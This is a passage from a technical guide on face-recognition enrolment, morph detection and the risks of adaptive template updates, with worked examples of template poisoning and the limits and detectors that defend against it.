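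All three problems occur in the public photo collections that researchers use. Wu, Tian and colleagues (*What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?*, 2024) searched a large training collection for people who also appeared in common test sets. The 388 people in one test set matched 1,317 supposedly different people in the training collection. Some of its folders contained pictures of the wrong person, and some celebrities had several folders, perhaps for different film roles. The researchers also found copies and near-copies of the test images.

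Those pictures came from the web, where such confusion is unsurprising, but police photographs can have wrong names too. When Wu and colleagues built a new test set from police photographs, they had to discard 44 of about 9,600 pairs for this reason, even after software had removed the most suspicious ones.

Near-duplicates do matter in a system that averages similarity scores or fits its threshold to the owner's own images, because they can loosen it.

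Merging suspected double records can itself contaminate templates. If the software reports that Anna and her twin look like one person and a clerk merges their records, each twin's pictures end up in the other's template. A match between two names should therefore never trigger an automatic merge.

### The checks, in order

The image quality check comes first, because later comparisons can miss a duplicate if the picture is poor. In the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, searches with a low-resolution picture identified only a third of the men at the fixed threshold when the database held two images of each. A duplicate check will probably miss someone who enrols a second time with a picture like that.

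The next check is for fakes, such as a printed face held up to the camera or an edited file. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide to blended photographs, Ngan and Grother (2025) suggest examining the image file's metadata. It may give an implausible date or name the editing software, although a careful fraudster would change it.

The system then compares every pair of the person's images, which means 45 comparisons for ten images. Very high scores indicate near-duplicates and low ones may indicate another person, but the thresholds depend on the network. With the network that Wu and colleagues used, a similarity above 0.9 suggested a copy or near-copy. Between 0.5 and 0.8, pairs of the same person overlapped with pairs of different people, so the score alone could not distinguish them.

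Wu and colleagues cleaned mixed folders with software that groups similar images and keeps the largest group. This works when the wrong images are a small minority. Cole and colleagues replaced five of a victim's ten registration photographs with an attacker's, which left no majority to keep, though two groups of five should have looked suspicious.

Look-alikes are harder to catch by grouping. The software can link two images through a chain of similar ones, so a series of near-duplicates leading from Anna to Clara could put both women in one group. Comparing every image with a picture of certain origin, such as one that staff took after checking Anna's passport, avoids this problem, though it still may not separate twins.

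After that, the system searches the whole database for the new face. Innovatrics' *How do we best implement duplicate detection?* recommends a high threshold and a candidate list long enough to hold every match above it. A list limited to the best match might include Anna's existing record but omit a second one under another name.

In a large database, that list can be very long. Suppose one in a million comparisons between strangers produces a match, and each person has one image. The last column gives the total if the operator starts with an empty database and searches it before each enrolment.

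| People in the database | False candidates per search | Chance of at least one | Total while filling the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 50 million |

An office with 1,000 employees can run this check with almost no extra work. A passport office with ten million records and 1,000 applications a day would get 10,000 false candidates daily. It needs a threshold at which strangers match about once in a billion comparisons, which would leave ten a day.

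Good algorithms can reach that level with good photographs. According to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page by a company that took part, the best algorithm in the 12-million test missed 0.12% of the people it should have found, and 0.3% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match. If comparisons were independent, the 0.3% rate would mean one false match in four billion comparisons.

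Face recognition algorithms are more likely to confuse relatives than strangers. A 2025 NIST presentation shows two commercial algorithms wrongly matching a pair of twins, and a NIST researcher with her sister. Fewer than one in two million comparisons between strangers would produce scores that high. Twins and other multiples made up about 3% of US births in 2022, so a national database will contain many look-alikes whatever its match threshold.

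People have to review the remaining candidates. Grother describes two policies, in which reviewers look at either a fixed number of candidates per application, for example eight, or only those above a threshold. With a fixed list of eight, 1,000 applications a day require 8,000 comparisons, even if nobody has applied twice. A threshold reduces the work, but reviewers won't see any duplicate that scores below it.

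Reviewers should have more evidence than the two face images. Birth records can reveal a twin, and fingerprints can show whether two records belong to one person. Some databases, including some run by the US government, keep a separate entry for each photograph of the same person. Reviewers using these databases also need to know which entries belong to the same person, because otherwise every passport renewal looks like a duplicate.

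### One photograph that matches two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces. If Anna applies for a passport with a blend of her face and Clara's, both may be able to use it. This can happen with a single enrolled image, without repetition, drift or a change in the threshold.

*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, 2019) explains why one stored image can match two people. It uses "multiple-identity image" for any stored image that resembles more than one person, blended or not. In the networks studied, embeddings of two different people are usually about 90 degrees apart, and two embeddings of the same person are 40 to 60 degrees apart. A point halfway between two strangers' embeddings is only about 45 degrees from each, so it can match each person as well as an ordinary picture of them would.

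They first calculated how often a perfect image at the halfway point would match new pictures of both people. They set the threshold at a FAR of 0.1%, which the EU border agency Frontex recommends for automated gates. About 95% of these perfect images would match with frontal pictures taken under controlled conditions, but only about 40% with varied pictures from the web, because a new picture may be far from the one used to calculate the halfway point.

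They then tested real images on 10,000 random pairs drawn from 993 people, using the controlled pictures. Some images were blends of two photographs, and others were faces that a neural network generated from the halfway embedding. For comparison, they also searched 2.8 million ordinary photographs for a third person who resembled both. An attack counted as successful only if new pictures of both people matched.

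| Network under attack | Blended photograph | Generated face | Photograph of a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet128 | 37.2% | 76.9% | 8.6% |
| SENet256 | 44.0% | 71.0% | 3.8% |
| LtNet256 | 66.4% | 54.2% | 1.4% |

The generated faces were made for SENet128, but more than half also worked against LtNet256, which has a different design and partly different training data. Keeping the network secret therefore seems to protect less against these faces than against the crafted glasses of Lovisotto and colleagues, although the two attacks had different goals.

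A stricter threshold, with a FAR of 0.001%, reduced the success rate to 4–20% of attempts for blended photographs and 4–11% for generated faces. But the networks then recognised only 50–61% of genuine pairs in the web pictures, down from 82–84%. Few operators could accept such a low rate for pictures of this kind.

The pairs were chosen at random, and relatives would be easier to combine. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at the more similar half of the pairs, the success rate of blended photographs against LtNet256 rose from 66% to 77%.

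### How well software finds blended photographs

In Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, the more accurate algorithms tended to be more vulnerable to morphs. An algorithm that recognises people despite age and poor light also tends to accept a blended picture that is only half their face. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that this had changed little by 2026, although leading developers' ordinary error rates had fallen markedly over seven years. NIST hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also resist morphs. This makes geometric sense, because such software would have to accept a much smaller region around each face.

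Separate detectors come in two types. One examines a single photograph for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the eyes and nostrils. It can work well on morphs from programs used in its training, but often does very poorly on others. Printing and scanning the picture can also remove the traces. The other type compares the suspect photograph with a trusted picture of the applicant, and its accuracy varies less from one blending program to another.

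According to Biometric Update, a leading detector of the second type catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. Nobody knows how common morphs are. If ten of 100,000 applications contained one, this detector would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest applicants, so reviewers would examine roughly 140 cases for each morph found. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running comparison of detectors, uses a stricter setting, with false alarms on 0.3% of genuine photographs.

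An office that already searches its database for duplicates can use the same search to look for morphs. A genuine renewal photograph should match the applicant's old picture very well. A morph matches it less well, and may also match the second person if that person is on record. Ngan and colleagues tested this with eight algorithms and databases of 1.6 million people. The best results for renewals were:

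| Earlier photographs on record | Morphs found at 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Morphs found at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several per person | 83% | 98% |
| One each of the applicant and the second person | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant only | 65% | 77% |

The method hardly works for new applicants, because the search has nothing to compare if neither person is on record. In that case, the best algorithms detected only 0.2% of morphs at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. The renewal results may also be optimistic, because all the morphs came from one program and the researchers trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of image. The first row comes from a smaller set of photographs, so the extra pictures may not explain all of its advantage.

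Still, old photographs are worth keeping. If an office stores only the latest one, an accepted morph replaces the genuine picture that could have exposed it. At the next renewal, the office would compare the applicant with the morph.

Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office combine the duplicate search, comparisons with all earlier photographs and both types of detector. If the results consistently point to a morph, the office can require the applicant to have a new picture taken at a trusted place. They regard preventing the submission of morphs as one of the most effective defences, ideally by having trained staff take every photograph and send it directly to the office. Anna could then no longer submit a blend, but staff would have to check the identity of the person being photographed, because Clara could still sit in Anna's name.

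## Deciding when a stored face may change

Enrolment checks cover only images that people add on purpose. An adaptive system also adds images by itself, so the designer has to decide in advance which of those to accept, how long to keep them and how much they can change the template.

Two earlier examples show what each decision achieves. The worked example has ten enrolled images, radii of 0.5 and an attacker whose face is at a distance of 1. She gets in after 10 crafted images with a fixed window and 19 with a growing one. In the other example, with radii of 0.90, Clara is closer to being accepted because Anna's average has to drift only 0.35 before the phone lets Clara in.

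### No updates at all

A template that never changes cannot drift, so neither woman gets closer to matching it by presenting more images. But the system may refuse the owner more often as her appearance changes, though it is doubtful that this still matters much for adults.

Schulz and colleagues found that scores varied more from day to day than over their whole study of two and a half years. Between the first year and the third, the average score fell by about 0.006. At that pace it would take more than 70 years to reach the threshold of 0.755. This is not a forecast, but it shows how much margin a good algorithm has with good pictures. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti, 2025) measured ageing in compact 64-bit templates. Ten more years between two pictures of the same person typically added only one or two mismatched bits. The paper's accuracy figures are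 inconsistent with each other, so its result is useful only as a rough estimate of the size of this effect.

The case for updating rests largely on people who photograph themselves every day. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, collected such pictures of 46 people, covering up to twelve years. They enrolled each person's first five pictures and divided the rest into nine batches in order of time. The system updated its templates with one batch, and the researchers tested it on the next. The average EERs were:

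| Face representation | No updates | Add every image that passes | Keep only the five most central images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 128 numbers | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| Older method without a neural network | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

Adding every accepted image to the template worked no better than leaving the template unchanged, probably because some of those images were of other people. With the better version of FaceNet, careful selection removed three quarters of the errors.

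That comparison may overstate the benefit of updating. The first five pictures of a daily series are likely to be near-duplicates, so the fixed template started with little variety. Five varied pictures might have narrowed the gap without any updates, but the experiment didn't test that. People who publish such series also tend to do so because their appearance changes.

Orrù later extended the collection to 98 people. With five enrolled pictures and no updates, FaceNet identified 92% of pictures correctly in series shorter than two years, 94% in series of two to five years and 82% in longer ones. With two stronger networks, ResNet50 and SeNet50, the EER stayed below 2.5% without updates even in the longest series. Selective updating still lowered the EER, but there was less room for improvement.

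Slides by Grother with data up to 2026 describe the improvement in face recognition as broad and durable, and list very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining sources of error. The problem is severe for very young children. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) compared pictures from a first session with later ones over two years. Results were best at the first follow-up, but even then the top network recognised only 47.55% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1%. Unsupervised updates would help little, because a system that rejects more than half of a child's pictures can learn only from the rest, so a parent would have to enrol the child again.

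For adults, a varied enrolment, repeated every few years, therefore seems the sounder default. Ganmati and colleagues suggest re-enrolment every five to ten years, while Schulz and colleagues recommend either periodic re-enrolment or adaptation. Grother urges operators to replace old algorithms regularly. A new algorithm can improve recognition without drift, but the operator needs the original photographs or a new enrolment, because embeddings from different networks are not comparable.

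Automatic updates are easier to justify on a phone, which has to recognise its owner in poor light or from an awkward angle. If the designer allows them, the remaining choices determine how risky they are.

### Confirmation with a PIN or password

If every update requires the PIN, an attacker who doesn't know it makes no progress. But Clara may well know the PIN, and then it can even help her, as it apparently helped the brothers with Face ID.

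A designer can reduce this risk by requiring the new image to resemble the original enrolment as well. The phone should also ask whether to add the face, because someone who types a PIN to read a message has not necessarily agreed to change who can unlock the phone. The drawback is that owners face an extra question, and if they always dismiss it, the stored face will not adapt.

### A stricter update threshold

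A stricter update threshold slows a deliberate attack and keeps out most accidental contamination. With an update radius of 0.45 instead of 0.90, practically none of Clara's ordinary pictures would enter Anna's template. But if Anna's own pictures typically lie 0.5 from her average, the stricter radius would also exclude more than half of them. Biggio and colleagues observed the extreme case, where most templates never changed.

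The most detailed measurements of this trade-off concern typing patterns. *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013) used recordings of 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions. The first session served as enrolment. In each later session, the system received the owner's 50 samples in their original order, mixed with other people's samples, which made up 30% to 80% of the total. Earlier tests had kept the total constant, so a high proportion of other people's samples left few genuine ones to learn from.

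The system kept two versions of each template, one with a fixed window and one with a growing window. It compared every new sample with both and averaged the scores. If a sample passed the update threshold, the system added it to both versions.

Giot and colleagues used two measures. The impostor update selection rate is the share of other people's samples that the system wrongly adds. The genuine update miss rate is the share of the owner's samples that it fails to add. They ran each test 50 times with two update thresholds:

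| | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| How they set the threshold | 1% of other people's samples pass at enrolment | Equal error rate at enrolment |
| Impostor samples wrongly added | Below 0.1% | Below 10% at attack rates up to 50%, rising over time at the highest rates |
| Genuine samples missed | Over 84% | Under 26% |
| EER compared with no updates | Somewhat better at every attack rate | Much better up to 50%, less so above |

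The paper's text gives the 0.1% rate, but the scale of its chart suggests the rate was at times slightly higher. A second collection, with 100 people and five sessions, gave similar results. The permissive setting missed about a third of genuine samples, and the strict one missed more than 90%.

At an attack rate of 80%, each session contained 50 genuine samples and 200 from other people. With the strict setting, the system added at most eight genuine samples per session and about one sample from another person every five sessions. With the permissive setting, it added at least 37 genuine samples per session. If it also added a fifth of the samples from other people, those 40 would make up about half of the new data.

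The permissive system still had a lower EER than one without updates. Giot and colleagues think that the many genuine samples made up for the wrong ones. It probably also helped that the wrong samples came from dozens of people with different typing habits, so they did not all pull the template in one direction, as repeated samples from one person would have. None of these people tried to imitate the owner, and Giot and colleagues say that gradual, deliberate attacks need additional defences.

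The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to faces, which vary less from day to day than typing does. Face recognition still requires a choice between the two kinds of error, but that choice can differ for unlocking and updating. Refusing to unlock annoys the owner at once, but she will hardly notice one missed update.

### A growing window, a fixed window or both

The growing window is harder to shift but adapts more slowly to a change such as a new beard. Saving memory is a weak reason to prefer the fixed window on a phone, because a FaceNet embedding in Orrù's experiments takes 128 bytes, so a thousand take about 128 kilobytes. That may be too much for a smart card.

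The double template of Giot and colleagues is a compromise between the fixed and growing windows. In the worked example, it would let the attacker in after 13 images, compared with 10 for the fixed window and 19 for the growing one. This is closer to the result for the fixed window, the weaker of the two, because the template's fixed half moves quickly and shifts the average score.

### Selecting among the images that pass

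A window discards images by age, but a system can also choose which ones to keep. Such methods first classify each new image as the owner's or not, then select from those accepted as the owner's.

Rattani and colleagues proposed one such method for fingerprints in 2012. As Orrù explains it, the software links all labelled and new samples in a network according to their similarity, then spreads the known identities along these links to estimate the probability that each new sample belongs to the owner. Samples above 50% become candidates, and the software adds those that most reduce its remaining uncertainty. Giot and colleagues report that the method outperformed plain self-updating in a test where a third of the samples came from other people. It even outperformed updating with correctly labelled samples, because it left out uninformative ones.

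Another method filters out near-duplicates as redundant. It adds an image that passes the update threshold only if the lighting differs from that of the stored pictures. This keeps the template small and varied, but different lighting is not evidence of identity. If Clara's picture passes the update threshold, the method is more likely to add it if the lighting is unusual.

In 2019, Orrù and colleagues kept nearly all impostors out with two methods that do almost the opposite and keep the images that lie closest together. The first method sorts the embeddings of all enrolled people into as many groups as there are people. It assigns each group to whoever has the most images in it and keeps the images nearest the group's centre. The second keeps the set of images with the smallest distances between them. Results differed little between templates of five, six and seven images.

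The choice of network also mattered a great deal. In the collection of 59 people, some update methods let in many impostors with the older representation, and the scale for the impostors' share of the template runs to 45%. That share stayed below 16% for every method with FaceNet and below 2% with ResNet50.

Orrù also tested random selection, which was meant to represent a human supervisor, and it did worse than these methods. This doesn't show that software selects better than people, because a supervisor who looks at the pictures would at least notice many of the strangers.

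These experiments did not test one weakness of keeping the closest images. Suppose Anna's template holds six varied pictures, and six frames of Clara taken within a second all pass the update threshold. Clara's frames are nearly identical, so the distances between them are the smallest, and the second version would keep all six and discard every picture of Anna.

Removing near-duplicates first would prevent this. Only one of Clara's frames would then remain among Anna's six pictures, and it would be the first dropped because it lies furthest from the others. With a growing window and the centroid rule, however, such a filter would also remove the owner's own near-duplicates, whose added weight makes the template harder to shift.

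### Keeping the original enrolment and limiting the distance from it

A system can keep the enrolled images permanently and let only the later ones come and go. Under the centroid rule, this alone limits the drift. Suppose the template always contains m original images and at most k recent ones, all with equal weight. Each new image can lie at most one update radius d beyond the current average. However many images the attacker sends, the average can then never drift further than

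D = kd/m

At that point, the pull of the original images exactly balances the most that the recent ones can do. With ten original images and Anna's update radius of 0.90, the limits are:

| Recent images | Furthest possible drift | Share of a lasting change that the average follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 30 | 2.70 | 75% |

Clara needs a drift of 0.35, which five recent images can produce but three cannot. The last column shows the drawback of using only three, which is that the average moves less than a quarter of the way towards Anna's new look.

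Under the nearest-sample rule, keeping the originals protects Anna's own access but does not keep anyone else out.

A limit on total distance from the original enrolment works under both rules. Under the averaging rule, the system stores the original average where updates cannot alter it, and refuses any update that would move the template too far from it. Under the nearest-sample rule, it checks each new image against the original images instead. If the system compared each new template only with the previous version, a long series of small steps would pass every check.

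With a limit of 0.3 in the worked example, the average stops 0.7 short of the target at distance 1, so the attacker's face stays outside the acceptance radius of 0.5 however many images the attacker submits.

The same limit protects less well against a look-alike. Clara's typical distance can fall from 1.25 to 0.95, just outside Anna's radius of 0.90. If her pictures vary as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the phone would accept about 37% of them. A limit of 0.1 would reduce this to about 5%. But Anna's ordinary pictures alone move a fixed-window average by about 0.11, so a limit that tight would constantly block harmless updates.

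If a template accepts faces within a radius r and may drift at most C from the original average, it can never accept a face more than r + C from that average. A designer can therefore measure the FAR of unchanged templates with the acceptance radius widened to r + C. The result is a ceiling on the share of strangers' images that any permitted drift could make acceptable. Drift could make any face within the wider radius acceptable, but not all of them at once, because the threshold itself stays at r.

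The limit also protects the owner from being locked out completely, since the template cannot move far from her original pictures. If her appearance changes by more than the limit, she has to enrol again. The system can suggest this when the template reaches the limit, preferably after asking for the PIN.

### Expiry and limits on frequency

Expiry limits how long a mistaken update lasts. Face ID, for example, discards added data after a limited number of matches. Counting matches suits a phone that is used often, but on a tablet that someone unlocks twice a month, a relative's picture could stay for a year unless there is a time limit.

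Added data must not be able to renew itself, however, so only a match with the original enrolment should justify a new addition.

Limiting how often the stored face may change spreads an attack over more time but does not reduce the number of images it needs. With one update a day, the worked attack takes 10 or 19 days instead of one sitting, and Anna's own pictures are likely to be used on some of those days. Suppose Clara visits every Sunday and gets that day's update, while Anna supplies the other six. With a fixed window of ten, Clara's most effective images would never move the average more than about 0.19 of the 0.35 she needs, provided Anna's pictures stay centred on Anna's original average.

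The owner also waits longer for the stored average to adapt. When Anna changes her hair, it takes about a week to move halfway to her new look. The system must select which of the day's matches to use. A random choice is safer than always taking the first match after midnight, because an attacker can plan for that.

The two limits work best when the original enrolment is permanent. If the system adds at most one image a day and deletes it after three days, the template never holds more than three recent images. With ten original images, Anna's average can then drift by at most 0.27, which is too little for Clara's typical picture to be accepted.

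### Fake-face detection before an update

Crafted attacks usually need images that lie between two real faces, so the attacker has to use a print, a screen or a disguise. A check for a live, undisguised face can stop these images before they reach the template. Giot and colleagues recommend a similar check for typing systems but describe it as an unsolved problem there.

If the check misses one fake in ten, an attacker needs about 100 attempts to get the 10 accepted images in the worked example. The real number could be much lower, because a fake that passes once will probably pass again. The designer can make the check stricter for updates than for unlocking, since a false alarm during an update only means that the owner's stored face misses one update.

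Clara presents her own live, undisguised face, so even a perfect check for fake faces would let her through. Stopping her requires a limit on how far the template may drift or, as Lovisotto and colleagues propose against poisoning, a detector that examines how successive updates change the template.

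## Detecting contamination and restoring a clean template

Even with limits on updates, some wrong images will enter a template. A detector checks recent updates for signs of this so that the system can undo them. Published detectors check how far the average has moved, whether the template still matches its owner, or whether successive updates shift the average in the same direction.

### How far the average has moved

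*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) proposed a check called template sanitization, which Russu, a co-author, explains in his thesis. The system stores its last few averages. After each update, it checks whether the current average lies inside a sphere centred on the average from k updates earlier. If it does, the centre moves forward by one update. If it doesn't, the system discards those k updates, restores the earlier average and can alert an administrator.

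The check relies on attack images all pushing the average the same way, whereas the effects of an owner's pictures largely cancel out.

The sphere's radius must be smaller than the distance an attack can move the average in k updates. On Anna's phone, with a fixed window of ten and an acceptance radius of 0.90, one image moves the average by at most 0.09, so five move it by at most 0.45. Clara needs to move it only 0.35, so the sphere's radius must be below 0.35. With a radius of 0.20, an attack at full speed triggers the check at the third image, when the average has moved 0.27.

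A patient attacker can avoid this. Images that lie 0.40 from the current average move it by only 0.04 each, so five of them just stay within the sphere. Clara then gets in after nine images instead of four. A sphere of radius 0.10 would raise that to 18 images. But if Anna's own pictures typically lie 0.5 from their centre, five of them would move the average by about 0.10, and the system would discard harmless runs about half the time.

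Russu acknowledges that smaller steps can get past the check, but argues that the attack would then take significantly more images. He tested the check on one attacker and one victim. The attack began after a handful of ordinary attempts by the owner and other people. The system detected it after four images and restored an earlier average. Without the check, the same attack succeeded. The test included too few ordinary attempts to show how often the check discards harmless updates, and Russu did not try the slower attack.

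The restored average may still be contaminated. Suppose Clara's first eight images each move the average 0.04 towards her, and the ninth moves it 0.09. The ninth triggers the check, but going back five updates leaves the first four in place. The average is still 0.16 closer to her than at the start, nearly half the shift she needs.

### Whether the template still accepts its owner

Kloft and Laskov proposed a check for web servers that uses held-out data, meaning genuine samples the system never adds to the template. The system regularly compares these samples with the current template. If it rejects more than a set share of them, it restores a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while.

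Kloft and Laskov trained the program on 1,000 normal requests, with a radius that should make it refuse about one normal request in 1,000, and held out another 500. They simulated attacks of up to 10,000 steps, varying the share of the data that the attacker supplied, and chose a limit of 0.5% to avoid alarms over small disturbances. The third refusal among the 500 held-out requests exceeds that limit.

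Lowering the refusal limit from 5% to 0.5% would help Anna. If an attacker supplies a quarter of the accepted images, the stricter limit reduces the maximum expected drift from 0.40 radii to 0.34, below the 0.39 that Clara needs. However, the phone would need at least 200 held-out pictures of Anna, because with fewer, a single refusal would exceed 0.5%. Ten pictures would be a crude test, because a template that refuses one in five of the owner's pictures would still accept all ten about 11% of the time.

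Lovisotto and colleagues object that a biometric system has no held-out data for its user. A designer could hold out some of the enrolment images, but that makes the template easier to shift. With seven enrolled images instead of ten, Clara needs three attack images instead of four.

Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, and adding it only when there is enough to estimate the refusal rate. A busy web server collects plenty of data in a day, but a phone may get a few dozen pictures. Nobody has confirmed whose pictures these are, so attack images that the system accepts would lower the measured refusal rate and hide the problem.

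Even with enough held-out data, the check would miss a poisoned template that still accepts its owner. Refusals of the owner hardly rose during the attacks by Lovisotto and colleagues, so the check would have had little to detect. In the 2012 experiment by Biggio and colleagues, refusals did rise, but only after the system had begun to accept some of the attacker's own pictures.

The check is better suited to attacks that lock the owner out, such as the fingerprint attack by Xue and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested the check on faces or fingerprints.

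### Whether successive updates point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a detector that ignores distance and looks only at direction. For each new embedding xᵢ, the system calculates its difference from the current average c:

Δxᵢ = c − xᵢ

It then calculates the cosine of the angle between two successive differences:

cos θᵢ₊₁ = (Δxᵢ · Δxᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δxᵢ‖ × ‖Δxᵢ₊₁‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two differences, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine is close to 1 if both images lie in the same direction from the average, and negative if the directions are more than 90 degrees apart. If it is above a set limit, the system treats the updates as poisoning and removes them.

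Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and Anna's average was at (0, 0). Two attack images lie at (0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2). Their dot product is 0.32 and the product of the vectors' lengths is 0.33, so the cosine is 0.98, an angle of 12 degrees. If the second image is instead an ordinary picture of Anna at (−0.2, 0.5), the dot product is −0.07 and the cosine is −0.21, an angle of 102 degrees. A cosine limit of 0.80 would flag only the first pair.

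This is the only one of the three detectors that researchers have tested on a large number of legitimate face updates. Lovisotto and colleagues used 1,132,994 updates from photographs of the victims in their attack experiment. They built sequences in which the victim always had facial hair, always wore glasses, held their head at a similar angle or was about the same age, and compared these with sequences of crafted images.

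The EER in this test is the detector's own error rate at the setting where the share of legitimate updates it flags equals the share of poisoned updates it misses.

| What the legitimate updates had in common | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head angle | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Age, within three years | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
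| All of these combined | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The limit transferred well between FaceNet and ResNet-50. Applying the VGG16 limit to ResNet-50, however, raised one of the two error rates to 13.9%, and to 27% for glasses. A manufacturer who changes the network should therefore set the limit again.

The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. That rate is surprisingly high, since two attack images give only one pair to compare and the detector misses 5–8% of pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the first two attack images line up better than later ones, which the attacker adds after the average has moved.

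The detector also cannot assess the first attack image until there is another to compare it with. This hardly matters under the centroid rule, but under the nearest-sample rule one image is often enough to let the attacker in. The system could prevent this by waiting to add each new image until it has compared that image with the next one.

### Why sunglasses and desk pictures can look like poisoning

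Anna's pictures with a new pair of sunglasses all differ from her older pictures in the same way, so their embeddings tend to lie in the same direction from her average embedding. The detector responds to that shared direction, whatever its cause. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that sunglasses have an especially consistent effect because they were rarer in the networks' training photographs than variations in head angle and age, which the networks had more opportunity to learn to ignore.

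A beard or moustache can have the same effect. The researchers show that one man's pictures with a moustache form a separate cluster, and note that template sanitization could block such legitimate updates too. In their test of the direction detector, though, facial hair caused only slightly more errors than age did.

The 14% for glasses probably understates the problem. It applies to a limit chosen for glasses alone, at which the detector also misses 14% of poisoned updates. With the common limit for all factors, the detector misses only about 8%, so that limit must be stricter and must flag more than 14% of the updates with glasses.

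Near-duplicates could cause even more false alarms. Suppose Anna unlocks her phone twice at her desk, and both embeddings lie 0.40 from her average and 0.05 from each other. The cosine between their directions from the average is 0.99, higher than for the attack images in the two-dimensional example. The test would have included few such pairs, because it used varied photographs of each person in random order. If someone unlocks their phone every few minutes in the same chair, the false alarm rate could be far higher than 8%. Discarding near-duplicates before the direction check would avoid most of these alarms.

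### An attacker who knows about the checks

The direction detector compares each update only with the one before it. If Anna unlocks her phone between two attack images, the detector doesn't compare them with each other, and the cosines may look normal. The system could compare each new image with the last five. But if each comparison has a 7% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, about 30% of legitimate updates would trigger one.

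An attacker could also vary the direction deliberately. Suppose the images lie alternately 45 degrees to the left and right of the straight line from Anna's average to Clara. Successive directions are then at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. The sideways movements cancel out, and each image still moves the average 71% as far towards Clara as a direct one would. The system accepts Clara after six images instead of four.

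Template sanitization would detect this zigzag because it measures how far the average has moved, regardless of the route. The direction detector would flag the slow attack that avoids template sanitization, as long as its small steps all point the same way. Running both checks therefore leaves an attacker fewer options, but in the example, an attack that is both slow and zigzagging would still succeed after about ten images.

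These counts again assume that the attacker controls the embeddings exactly, but they show that the two checks mainly slow down a well-informed attacker. Neither Russu nor Lovisotto and colleagues tested an attacker who adapted to their detector. Only a fixed limit on the distance from the original enrolment holds regardless of how fast or in which direction the template moves.

A look-alike who presents her own face should be easier to detect, since all her pictures lie in roughly the same direction from the owner's average. But nobody seems to have tested that either.

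### Ten poisoned updates among 10,000

Poisoned updates are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 updates are poisoned, and the detector misses 7% of those and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. It will catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 700 of the 9,990 legitimate updates, so only about one alarm in 76 is real.

With a million phones that each make one update a day, a manufacturer would face about 70,000 false alarms daily. The detector would be unusable if every alarm locked an account or sent a case to security staff.

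But the system could skip just one update after a false alarm. Owners would then lose 7% of their updates, and most would never notice. The response to an alarm matters as much as the error rate. If the system discarded the last five updates at every alarm, as template sanitization might, the same 700 alarms could remove up to 3,500 updates, more than a third of the total.

Some owners would also trigger more false alarms than others. Someone with new sunglasses would trigger them repeatedly, and updates like these are the ones the template needs most. The detector would still let many of them through, so the template would adapt more slowly but would not stop adapting. If an owner keeps triggering alarms, the system can ask for the PIN and offer a new enrolment.

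Because skipping an update does so little harm, a designer can also set a stricter limit than the one at the EER, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. More drastic steps, such as restoring an old template, need stronger evidence than one alarm.

### Going back to a trusted template

To undo contamination, a system needs records from before the contamination began. It should keep dated copies of the template and note when each sample arrived and whether it came at enrolment, after an ordinary match, or after a refusal followed by a PIN. The copies are essential if the system stores only an average, as an average-out window allows, because it cannot otherwise remove a bad sample.

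Deleting the suspicious image is often not enough, because the system may have accepted other images as a result of it. Suppose one of Clara's pictures enters Anna's template on Monday, and by Friday the system has added three more that the original template would have rejected. Deleting Monday's picture leaves the other three in place. It is safer to restore the last trusted version from before the first doubtful update, and to stop updates during the investigation.

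The system can then compare the later images with the trusted template and restore those that pass, which keeps Anna's recent pictures. But it must leave out every suspect image, because the first image of an attack already passed against a clean template and would pass again.

Rolling back to the last template saved before the alarm may restore a contaminated template, since a slow attack may have started weeks earlier. A saved template is trustworthy if somebody checked whose face it contained, as with a supervised enrolment.

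If there is no such version, the owner has to enrol again. In an office, staff can check an identity document and then take varied new pictures, without reusing any old samples. At home, nobody supervises enrolment, so the owner should first change the PIN if anyone else knows it. Otherwise, that person could add their own face again.

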